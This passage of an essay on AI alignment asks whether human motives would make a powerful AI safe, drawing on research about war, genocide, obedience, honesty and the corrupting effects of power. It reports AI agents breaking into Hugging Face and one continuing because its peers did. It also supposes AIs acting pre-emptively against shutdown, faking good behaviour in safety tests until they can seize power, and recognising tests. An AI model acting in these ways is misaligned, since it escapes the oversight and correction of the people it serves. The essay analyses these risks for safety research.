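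In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (Bowles, 2013), Bowles replies that Fry and Söderberg asked what share of killings were acts of war, while he had asked what share of all deaths came from conflict between groups. The difference matters for the Tiwi of northern Australia. They accounted for 69 of the 148 lethal events, and Fry and Söderberg treat them as an exceptionally violent outlier. By Bowles's measure, they were less violent than average, with 10% of deaths due to conflict between groups, so leaving them out would raise his average.

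Older remains can't settle the dispute. Clear signs of massacre appear only in the past 15,000 years or so, which some researchers take as evidence that war is recent. But Glowacki notes that Africa has only a dozen or so informative sites with human remains from the preceding 200,000 years, and most of those yielded only teeth or fragments. Even a whole skeleton may show no sign of a violent death. Among victims of the wars between US troops and Native Americans, only about one arrow in three had damaged bone. And a spear wound looks the same whether the killer was a jealous neighbour or a raiding party.

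Glowacki also collects evidence of early peace. People in southern Africa exchanged eggshell beads across more than 3,000 kilometres, beginning about 50,000 years ago. In the Andaman Islands, where groups raided each other's camps at dawn, former enemies met for a ceremony in which the visitors acted out their anger, and then everyone sat down and wept together. Glowacki concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups both go back well before farming. This could be true even if killing between groups was uncommon. He also denies that an evolved capacity for war makes war inevitable.

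The evidence can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Fry and Söderberg's cases show that much of the killing among foragers was personal, but not how often foragers went to war. Some groups in Bowles's figures lost many members to conflict with other groups, but the figures don't establish that 14% was typical of prehistoric life.

### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has become far less dangerous to the average person. At the prehistoric sites he uses, violence caused an average of about 15% of deaths. His figure for the twentieth century is about 3%, including deaths from genocides and man-made famines. The 15% figure comes from the same kind of evidence as Bowles's average and has the same problems.

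His case is stronger for recent decades, when records are better. Around 1950, during the Korean War, there were more than 20 battle deaths per 100,000 people a year. In the early 2000s there was less than 1. The rate has risen since, and Rustad notes that there were more battle deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty combined. But the 153,000 battle deaths in 2025 still amount to about 1.9 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the 1950 rate. Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) warns that the long series switches datasets in 1989 and that the two may differ somewhat in their coding practices, but the drop is too large for that to explain.

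In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states use force against each other, relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. He found no steady decline over two centuries, although the rate dropped after the Cold War, and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. Both he and Pinker could be right. A person's risk of dying in war can fall while governments remain as ready to fight as before, because the population grows or because no small war happens to become a large one.

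Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb raise a statistical objection in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). Most wars are fairly small, but a few are so large that they account for most of the deaths. An average death toll taken over a period without one of these enormous wars will therefore be much too low. They estimate that the true average is about three times the average in their historical data.

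The same problem makes the 80 years of peace between the great powers hard to interpret. If wars on the scale of the Second World War came at random, once a century on average, there would still be about a 45% chance (e^(−80/100)) of going 80 years without one. Aaron Clauset calculated in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out statistically from the earlier record.

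Pinker has replied that his book discusses these rare, enormous wars and does not claim that another is impossible. The objection shows only that the records are too short to tell whether the risk has changed, so answering that question would require other evidence, such as evidence about nuclear weapons or the growth of trade. Pinker's data are good evidence that the decades after 1950 became less deadly, but they are a poor basis for predicting the next century.

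Rare disasters matter a great deal if human conduct is the benchmark. The Second World War, with its famines and massacres, killed roughly 400 people per 100,000 in each of its six years, more than 100 times the rate in 2025. Someone who studied only how people behaved in 2005 would not learn that they are capable of killing on the scale of 1942.

### Who does the killing

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of just under 500 men from Hamburg that the Nazi regime sent to occupied Poland. Their average age was 39, most were working-class, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. On 13 July 1942, near the village of Józefów, their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He reminded them that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse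 any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

About a dozen men stepped forward to be excused, and Trapp protected them. Others slipped away or asked for different duties once the shooting began, but the battalion killed around 1,500 people that day. By the end of 1943 it had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced 45,000 onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to firing squads avoided killing. In the trials after the war, no defence lawyer could document a case in which refusing to shoot unarmed civilians had led to severe punishment.

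Browning explains the killing mainly by conformity. A man who refused left a horrible job to his comrades and risked their contempt, and most of those who refused said they were too weak, not that the killing was wrong. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and argued that the men killed because they believed Jews deserved to die. Both historians relied heavily on statements the men gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. German law treated racial hatred as a base motive, which could make a killing murder, so the men had good reason not to mention it. Browning later pointed to 14 men from Luxembourg in the battalion, who had not grown up under Nazi rule and seem to have behaved much like the others. But the group is too small, and too little testimony about it survives, to settle the question.

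The Rwandan genocide involved far more people. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (2004), the political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing, equal to 14% to 17% of active adult Hutu men. Most of these men did not kill, but far too many did for a rare disorder to explain it. About 1% of adults meet a strict definition of psychopathy. Even if the rate among Hutu men was 2% and every psychopath took part, psychopaths would have made up at most about one in seven of the killers.

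For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators. They most often said they joined because other Hutus pressured them, and many spoke of fear. In April 1994 somebody had shot down the president's plane, a mainly Tutsi rebel army was advancing, and officials were telling people that their Tutsi neighbours were accomplices of the rebels. Few described hating Tutsis before the war. Like Browning's policemen, these prisoners had an obvious motive to blame pressure. Straus also thinks that a minority of especially aggressive men did much of the killing. Callous men may well have been overrepresented in that minority, but it depended on many others to staff roadblocks and search for victims.

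*Propaganda and Conflict* (David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates that broadcasts by the hate radio station RTLM caused about 10% of participation in the Rwandan genocide. The study compares nearby villages with good and poor reception, since hills blocked the signal in some of them, and finds that more people took part where reception was good. False beliefs may have caused more than a tenth of participation, because rumours and official speeches also reached people without a radio.

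In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the other man was an actor. Twenty-six of the 40 went all the way to 450 volts, even though many sweated, trembled and protested. Obedience depended heavily on the situation in other versions of the experiment. When two other apparent volunteers refused to continue, only four of 40 participants went to the end. When somebody else pressed the switch and the participant only had to help with the test, 37 of 40 went to the end.

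Milgram thought that people in such situations stop seeing themselves as responsible and act as agents of an authority. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought they were contributing to worthwhile science. When participants hesitated, the experimenter first asked them to go on, then told them that the experiment required it, and only at the end said that they had no other choice. In a partial replication by Jerry Burger, nobody who heard this last instruction continued. This is some evidence for Haslam and Reicher's view, because people who were simply obeying should have responded best to the most direct order.

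In Milgram's account, a killer leaves moral judgment to the authority giving the orders, while in Haslam and Reicher's he judges the killing to be right because it serves a cause he believes in. The second account fits Trapp's speech better, since Trapp gave his men a reason as well as an order. Neither account attributes the killing to a mental disorder. The experiments are weaker evidence about genocide, because some participants suspected that the shocks were fake, and all of them were done after an hour instead of returning to the work for more than a year.

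The inequality for the woman who fears a stranger, p × L > w × H, can be extended to cover these cases. A policeman at Józefów also faces a cost for refusing, S, so he shoots if

p × L + S > w × H

The villagers posed no threat, so p, the chance of an attack, is zero. H, the harm a man would do by shooting one of them, is a death. If he dreads his comrades' contempt a hundredth as much as his own death, then S, the harm that contempt does him, is 0.01 × H, and he shoots only if w, the weight he gives to a stranger's harm, is below 0.01. Pressure this mild could make him kill only someone whose life hardly mattered to him. Browning and Goldhagen therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and Browning himself wrote that Jews stood outside the men's circle of human obligation. Fear and propaganda instead raise p, as in Rwanda, until a man thinks he is defending his family.

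There is fairly good evidence that people without mental disorders take part in mass killing out of loyalty, obedience, fear and false belief. The evidence is indirect, because nobody gave the policemen or the Rwandan farmers a diagnostic interview at the time. But recruiters had not picked the policemen for cruelty, and too many Rwandans took part for psychopathy or psychosis to account for most of the killers. It is harder to say how much each motive contributed, because nearly all the testimony comes from people who had something to gain by choosing one explanation over another.

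### Loyalty and hostility evolving together

A soldier may risk his life for his comrades and care nothing for the people he is shooting at. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) propose an evolutionary explanation for this combination, which they call parochial altruism. Altruism here means accepting a personal loss to benefit one's own group, and parochialism means hostility to outsiders.

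Altruism and hostility to outsiders are hard to explain on their own. Altruists lose out to selfish members of their own group, who benefit from their help without helping in return, and people who are hostile to outsiders miss the gains from dealing with them peacefully. Choi and Bowles used a computer simulation to test whether the two traits could spread together. They began with 20 groups of 26 agents, all tolerant and selfish, and let new traits appear by mutation.

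When two groups meet, the probability that the meeting turns hostile is 1 minus the product of their shares of tolerant members. If it does, the probability of war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, who do the fighting. Suppose the first group has 80% parochial altruists and 20% tolerant members, while the second has 30% parochial altruists and 60% tolerant members. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%, and a hostile meeting leads to war half the time. The first group wins 75% of such wars and the rest are draws. Some fighters on both sides die, but the descendants of winning groups replace those of the losers.

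In the simulations, neither altruism nor parochialism (hostility towards outsiders) could survive alone, but together they could. Hostility caused wars, and groups won them through their members' altruism towards comrades. On this account, the same process produced both the readiness to sacrifice oneself for friends and the readiness to kill strangers.

The explanation only works if wars were frequent enough, which is why Bowles wanted to know how many hunter-gatherers died in them. His condition for altruism to spread can be written as

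F / (1 − F) > (c − B/n) / B, with B = 2ka

Here F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups instead of within them, c is how much an individual loses by being altruistic, and n is the size of the group. k is the chance that a group fights another in a generation, and a is how strongly a higher share of altruists improves the group's chance of surviving. With invented values of c = 0.03, n = 100, k = 0.3 and a = 1, B is 0.6 and the right-hand side is 0.04, so altruism spreads if at least about 4% of genetic variation lies between groups. If wars were ten times rarer, the requirement would rise to about 33%, making it much harder for altruism to spread this way.

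Bowles concluded that prehistoric wars were deadly enough for altruism to spread even when it required considerable sacrifice. That conclusion depends on the disputed mortality figures, although Bowles replied that it requires only that some groups fought some of the time. The model shows that loyalty and hostility could have evolved together, but not that they did. Even if they did, they are separable now, since many people are devoted to their families without hating anyone. Glowacki argues that people evolved to respond flexibly to their neighbours, with either war or peace. If he is right, an AI with human motives would be peaceful in some circumstances and warlike in others, and its designers would need to know which circumstances lead to each.

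### Which of these causes an AI would share

One argument for optimism is that an AI lacks most of what made ordinary people kill. It has no family for the authorities to threaten, no comrades whose contempt it would have to face, and no ancestors who won ancient wars. It has also learned from human writing, in which condemnations of genocide far outnumber defences of it.

Peer pressure may still have an equivalent among AI agents. Developers increasingly run them in large groups, where each can see what the others are doing. One of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. We can't tell whether it was conforming, as Browning's policemen did, or taking the others' behaviour as evidence of what was permitted. Either way, it carried on when it might have stopped if it had been working alone. Milgram's variation with two rebels suggests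 that a few open refusals would help, but a group of copies of one model may not include an agent inclined to refuse.

Developers deliberately train AI systems to obey. An AI that carried out every order would have been more useful to Trapp's superiors than his battalion was, because none of its copies would have stepped forward to be excused. This counts against obedience as a safety measure, but less clearly against corrigibility, since a corrigible AI could refuse to shoot civilians and still let people switch it off. If people do terrible things for causes they identify with, as Haslam and Reicher's account suggests, then an AI committed to its company's mission or its user's success might do such things without being ordered to.

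Propaganda can also mislead an AI. An AI could compare thousands of sources in the time a Rwandan farmer took to hear one broadcast, but whoever runs it can control what it sees. If it sees only its operator's reports, it is in much the same position as a village with one radio station. An AI also needn't feel fear to react as frightened people do, because it has a reason to act first if it expects an attack on the people it protects, or expects someone to shut it down before it has finished its work.

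Whether an AI would share human loyalty, and how strongly, depends on how people build it. A system with no social motives would not favour any group, but it would also lack sympathy. Byrnes hopes to build on two social motives, pleasure in other people's pleasure and the wish to be well regarded, and the effects of both depend on which people count. At Józefów the wish to be well regarded helped keep men in the firing squads, because the opinions that mattered to them were those of the other men in the battalion. An AI with the same wish might also fire if it cared only about its unit's opinion, but it might refuse if it cared what the villagers thought of it.

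## Whether people behave well when no one can stop them

The killers at Józefów and in Rwanda acted under pressure from the people around them. A powerful AI might face no such pressure, so it also matters how people behave when no one can punish or stop them. If human decency depends on people having roughly equal power, an AI with human motives would lose its restraint as it became more powerful than us.

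The philosopher David Hume made an early version of this argument in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to retaliate if we mistreated them. Hume thought we would be bound by humanity to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing without our consent. If a powerful AI took the same view of people, our welfare would depend entirely on its kindness.

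### The argument from unequal power

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, thinks psychopathic traits would be especially dangerous in an AI, but he doesn't consider everyone else harmless. He points to the record of autocrats and to the way people confine farm animals, neuter their pets and breed them for appealing traits. He adds that ordinary, law-abiding people become a little less honest when they are sure they won't be caught, and that they put themselves, their friends and their families first.

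People have nearly complete power over animals, so how they treat animals is a fair test of how they use such power, and most animals are treated badly. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them from intensive farms. Yet people also restrain themselves for the sake of animals that could never retaliate. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters backed a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. Byrnes remarks in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people generally want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice, which fits both facts. If an AI felt the same way about us, how well it treated us would depend on how much it had to sacrifice to do so.

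Another argument on LessWrong is that people stay aligned with one another mostly because of outside incentives. They need things from each other, fear retaliation, and live under laws, gossip and religion. A thought experiment removes these incentives by putting you on a desert island with a helpless stranger. You share no language, you find the stranger repulsive, food is limited, and nobody will ever learn what you did. The conclusion is that if you doubt a typical person would keep the stranger alive, you should also doubt that a typical person's values would make a superintelligent AI safe. One reader objected that keeping us alive might be no more of a burden to an AI than feeding a stray cat is to a person. This is a good objection to the assumption that food is scarce, but a weaker one to the rest of the thought experiment.

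Nobody can run the island experiment, but care homes are a mild version of it. In a 2019 review of elder abuse in institutions by Yongjie Yon and colleagues, 64% of staff admitted to abusing a resident in the past year. The figure includes neglect and psychological abuse, and many of these staff were overworked. It suggests that a good deal of mistreatment happens when one person depends completely on another, even with managers, laws and visiting relatives, but it isn't evidence that carers would let residents die if inspections stopped.

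The argument conflates being unobserved with being impossible to stop. A cashier who steals while alone is unobserved, but the police could arrest her if they found out. A dictator may commit his crimes in front of millions of people who can't stop him. A very powerful AI might be in both positions, since it could hide its actions and ignore anyone who objected.

### Honesty when nobody is watching

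In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards, a grocery list and usually a key. The assistant gave it to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, claimed to have found it in the street, and left. The researchers then waited 100 days to see whether anyone emailed the owner.

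Employees reported 40% of the wallets that contained no money and 51% of those that contained $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets contained $94.15, employees reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with $13.45 and 72% of those with $94.15. Americans asked to predict the results expected reporting rates to fall from 73% to 55% as the money increased.

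Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this. Cohn and colleagues checked whether security cameras, onlookers or state laws on lost property accounted for the effect of the money, and none of them did. They propose two other motives. One is concern for the owner. Employees reported wallets with a key, which is useful only to the owner, 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets without one. The other is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money.

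This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument from unequal power, in which people are honest only because they might get caught. But a stranger had handed each employee the wallet. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, points out that the stranger had apparently just decided not to keep the money, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. The stranger might also have come back to ask about the wallet.

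Emailing the owner is also a flawed measure of honesty. In 2023 Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 wallets in China, one of the lowest-ranked countries in the original study. Only about 27% of the employees sent an email, but about 78% of the wallets were still safe when the researchers came to collect them. So the original study probably underestimated honesty in some places.

Cheating games give a less flattering picture. In the best-known one, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the result to a researcher, who pays a dollar for a one, two dollars for a two, and so on. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies* (2019), analysed 565 experiments using this game and three others, with 44,050 choices in all. In the die games, people claimed about 30%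 of the extra money available from lying, which corresponds to an average report of

3.5 + 0.3 × (6 − 3.5) = 4.25

At most about half of the participants lied. Many liars exaggerated only as far as they could while still appearing honest, for example by reporting a four after rolling a three. More participants lied in laboratory experiments (49%) than in field experiments (26%), partly because researchers used different games in the two settings. Larger rewards increased lying only in a game where one player deceives another. Gerlach and colleagues also found substantial evidence of publication bias, so the true rates may differ somewhat.

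Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), combined data from 90 papers on the die game and similar tasks, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. They conclude that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and want to be seen as honest, and they think both preferences are needed to explain how people behave. An agent that could control what everyone saw could seem honest without being honest, so only the first of these preferences would give it a reason to tell the truth.

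These experiments show that many people are honest even without any real risk of being caught, and that many others cheat a little. But the stakes were small in all of them, so we cannot infer from them what someone would do if they could secretly gain something as valuable as control of a country.

### What power does to people in experiments

In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave power to randomly chosen students at a Swiss business school to test whether it corrupts. Random choice matters because people who seek power may already be different. In the first experiment, 162 students acted as leaders and decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers.

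In one experiment, a leader could leave the default payments alone, give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders were given more power by having three followers instead of one. Some were given more power through a fourth option, in which the leader gained 150 points and the followers lost 180. The estimated chance that a leader would choose an option that hurt the followers rose with both the number of followers and the addition of the fourth option.

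| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed hurting the followers. The leaders then made decisions over 15 rounds. During these rounds, 72 of the 168 leaders gained power, receiving more followers after the fifth round and the fourth option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the harmful choice beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never made that choice in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those who gained power.

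"Power" in this experiment included two things that might have changed behaviour by themselves. The fourth option tripled the reward for being selfish. Extra followers spread the same total loss over three people, so each lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have felt less cruel. This makes it hard to tell whether power changed the leaders or only tempted them more. Even if it only tempted them more, the results are still worrying, because power in the real world also brings larger temptations and more distant victims.

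*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) used a similar design and found that more followers reduced leaders' principled moral reasoning, while more options let them act selfishly. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports an experiment that told 206 people they had the best leadership scores but made only half of them the boss of a group task. Power made those with high testosterone more narcissistic, and they were then more willing to misuse their position. Bendahan's team also found that powerful leaders with high testosterone were the most corrupt.

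Other psychologists think power mostly reveals what a person is already like. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity, who did not see being moral as central to who they were, and with less among people with a strong one. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of earlier research, concludes that a person's traits may determine whether power has good or bad effects.

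Bendahan's results only partly fit this. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest protective effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people of good character will keep behaving well as they gain power.

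Larger reviews confirm that power makes people less inhibited, but their findings differ on whether it makes them worse. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, found less inhibited behaviour among powerful people across 269,534 participants. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), power has this effect more by changing how people feel than how they think. But less inhibited behaviour can be harmless, such as speaking first in a meeting. Zhang and Wei (2023) looked directly at unethical behaviour in 132 samples and found more of it among people with power but less among people with status, which roughly means the respect of others.

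Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results from experiments that made people feel powerful and then measured how helpful, generous or cooperative they were. They found no significant effect overall. When other people could see the behaviour, power increased prosocial behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations, enough to put the average person ahead of about 77% of the comparison group. When nobody could see, the estimate was a decrease of 0.37 standard deviations, though the confidence interval just included zero.

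The argument from unequal power predicts this pattern, but the data behind it are weak. Only ten results involved visible behaviour. Four of them have matching group sizes and shares of women, which suggests that they come from two experiments, each counted once as unpublished work and once as a publication. Some of the other estimates lie outside their own confidence intervals, apparently because a minus sign is missing. The difference between public and private generosity may be real, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

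Many of the experiments also manipulate the feeling of power rather than power itself, for example by asking people to write about a time when they were in charge. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, found that the two can have opposite effects. Feeling powerful made people less inhibited, but holding real power also had a direct inhibiting effect, perhaps because it comes with responsibilities. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, point out that many studies compare powerful people only with powerless ones, with no neutral group, so a difference may be due to powerlessness, which has its own bad effects. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, for instance, reports that having less power makes people lie more to promote themselves.

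The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous experiment on the subject and one of the least reliable. In Philip Zimbardo's 1971 study, students playing guards mistreated those playing prisoners, and Zimbardo attributed this to their roles. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners. When Haslam and Reicher ran a prison study for the BBC in 2002 without such coaching, the guards were uneasy about their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

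### Rulers nobody could stop

Experiments can't put people in charge of a state, so the record of governments is the closest thing we have to evidence of how people use great power. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He attributed only about 2 million of these deaths to democracies, and most of those victims were foreigners. His totals are rough, and his figure for the Soviet Union is far higher than most historians now accept, but no plausible correction would make democracies responsible for a large share of the deaths.

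Autocracies have also ruled more people and had more civil wars, so they have had more opportunities for mass killing. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff partly allowed for this by comparing 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. After she accounted for several other causes, the odds of such killing were about 3.5 times as high under autocracies as under democracies.

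Elections and courts mainly protect people who can use them. Alexander Downes found in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) that democracies were no less likely than autocracies to attack enemy civilians in wars between states. A democratic government answers to its own voters, not to the people it bombs. An AI would be in a similar position if its developer could switch it off but the people it had power over could not.

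These comparisons don't separate the effects of power from the character of the people who obtain it. Someone who becomes dictator by winning a civil war and purging his allies was probably ruthless before he took office. The same dice game that psychologists use to study cheating provides some evidence about who seeks less powerful jobs. In India, Hanna and Wang (2017) found that students who cheated were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where there is much less corruption, Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that honest students were more likely to want them. So whether power attracts dishonest people may depend on what they can get away with once they have it.

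King Leopold II of Belgium is a better comparison because he held limited and absolute power at the same time. At home he was a constitutional monarch, and during his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally ruled the Congo Free State, where no parliament restrained him. To force people there to collect rubber, his agents took hostages, burned villages and killed those who failed, and soldiers cut off hands. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million or more.

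The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that the difference between the two countries was whom Leopold had to please. Racism surely mattered too, since Leopold's victims were Africans he never met. But many Belgians shared his prejudices, and the worst of the violence declined after their parliament took over the Congo, although forced labour continued. Leopold had the same values in both countries, so those values alone would have been a poor guide to how he governed.

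Some unchecked rulers behave better than Leopold did. Jigme Singye Wangchuck inherited nearly absolute power in Bhutan at 16, and as an adult he pressed his reluctant subjects to accept elections and then abdicated. Yet in the early 1990s his government also drove out around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, about a sixth of the population. Someone who looked only at how he treated the Bhutanese majority would think he used his power with much more restraint than he did.

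Who holds power also seems to matter more when nobody can restrain them. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, examined 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Economic growth often changed after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but there was no clear effect in democracies. The study measured growth, so it is only indirect evidence about cruelty.

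Human autocrats are an imperfect model for an unstoppable AI, because other people can stop them. Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups. Many purges are attempts to prevent coups. A secure AI would have less reason to kill out of fear. But even the worst dictator needs soldiers, farmers and tax collectors, which gives him a reason to keep most of his subjects alive. An AI that could do all their work would not have that reason.

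### Whether pride can replace the fear of getting caught

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether Approval Reward, his name for the pleasure people take in being well regarded, would keep a superintelligent AI honest and helpful. He presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist argues that approval keeps people behaving well only when they have comparable power and can catch and shame one another. If an AI wanted admiration as some people want prestige, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The pessimist concedes that pride might keep someone honest for a while without an audience, but thinks it needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval. People do start behaving badly or strangely when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others.

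The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". This example is weak because Lee faced elections and, as Byrnes acknowledges, his power was not absolute. His government also held some opponents for years without trial. The optimist also suggests that even if people need occasional contact with others to stay decent, engineers might find out why and build an AI without that need. The pessimist doubts this, and the two leave the matter unsettled.

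The optimist has a stronger argument in Byrnes's own honesty, which at first seemed to come from imagining that he would get caught. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident that he is right, although he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, disagreeing in public would bother him more than being caught in such a lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes really fears failing to be honest and correct, because he takes pride in being both.

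Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic" and happens only "in a certain kind of setup". His evidence that they can survive is one man's introspection, but the experiments give it some support. The employees who returned the wallets with the most money seem to have cared about not being thieves, and DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people with a strong moral identity less selfish.

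The second part has at least as much support, since most of Bendahan's leaders broke their own standard once they had more power. A ruler can also be proud of the wrong things, or of his kindness to people he counts as his own. Leopold presented his rule in the Congo as a humanitarian mission against the slave trade. Even if he partly believed it, his pride would not have helped the people who collected his rubber.

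### The King Lear problem

If power changes how some agents behave, we would like to know which ones before giving them any. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses Shakespeare's *King Lear* to explain why this is difficult. Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once he has given up his power. Karnofsky argues that how someone treats you while you are in charge is weak evidence of how they will treat you once they are in charge. AI developers face the same problem because they can observe their systems only while people are still in control.

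A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI is sincerely well behaved and a 20% chance that it is waiting for an opportunity to seize power. A sincere AI passes a safety test 99% of the time. The other kind wants to pass, so it does so 95% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is sincere becomes

0.8 × 0.99 / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.807

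The test has raised our confidence from 80% to less than 81%. More tests of the same kind would add little, because an AI that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next.

Lear's daughters were lying, but sincere people can also abuse power. Some of Bendahan's students probably meant it when they said that a responsible leader wouldn't hurt the followers, but hurt theirs anyway once they had power. If an AI could change in the same way, a developer who could read its mind perfectly during testing would find only good intentions. Better lie detection would help catch an AI that hides bad intentions, but not one whose intentions change after it gains power.

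Developers can put an AI in a staged situation where it seems to have real power. This is useful if the AI believes the situation is real, but a very capable AI may notice that it is a test. Developers could also increase the AI's power in small steps and watch for changes at each one. This would catch a gradual decline like the one in Bendahan's experiment, but not an AI that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Developers have no safe way to test the last step, from an AI that people can overrule to one that they can't, before taking it.

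### Relying on law instead of shared values

People deal with the same uncertainty about one another mainly by keeping the ability to remove those in power. They don't know which candidate would become a tyrant, so they hold another election in a few years. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, draws a similar lesson for AI in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). If you had to move to another country, he argues, you would want to know whether you could earn a living, afford the things you like, and rely on the law to protect you from theft and violence. He doubts that you would compare surveys of what people there believe. He thinks we should judge future robots the same way, tolerating a wide range of values in them provided that they obey a law we can all accept.

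Relying on enforceable rules rather than good character fits much of the evidence about people. Leopold behaved very differently under Belgian law than without it, and the violence in the Congo fell when his power ended, without anyone having to improve his character. This approach also avoids the problem of deciding which human values to copy, since two people can keep a contract while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

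It is unclear who would enforce the law against agents much stronger than we are. Hanson argues that powerful machines would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to weaken it by robbing people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by emulated human minds, he compares humans to retirees. Workers could band together and take retirees' savings, but they rarely do, partly because the same property laws protect everyone else.

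Retirees, however, can vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The treatment of Native Americans is a less comforting precedent. Settlers in the United States enforced property law among themselves while their government repeatedly broke treaties with the people whose land they wanted. The settlers' own property remained secure because everyone understood that the law protected some people and not others. Powerful AIs could likewise protect their own property but not ours.

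Hanson's approach also needs many AIs, none strong enough to ignore the rest. Byrnes mostly imagines a single superintelligent AI with no rivals, which would not need a law to keep the peace with equals. People would then have to rely on that AI's values. In Hanson's scenario, they would have to make sure that the law the AIs kept among themselves continued to cover humans.

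## From rates in a population to the risk of one powerful agent

A small share of dangerous characters would also mean something different for Hanson's society of many AIs than for Byrnes's single superintelligence. By a strict definition, about 1% of adults have psychopathy, and a country of millions copes with them, though they do some harm. This doesn't show that the risk from one powerful AI with human values would be similarly manageable.

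### One character, a million copies

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why. Take a million people whose characters are independent, so that knowing one person's character tells you nothing about the next person's. Suppose 1.2% of them have psychopathy, which is the pooled estimate from studies using Hare's checklist. The expected number is 12,000, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the actual number typically strays from that, is

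√(1,000,000 × 0.012 × 0.988) ≈ 109

The actual number will almost certainly be between 11,600 and 12,400. For each person with the trait, there are about 82 without it, who can refuse to work for that person, vote against them or call the police.

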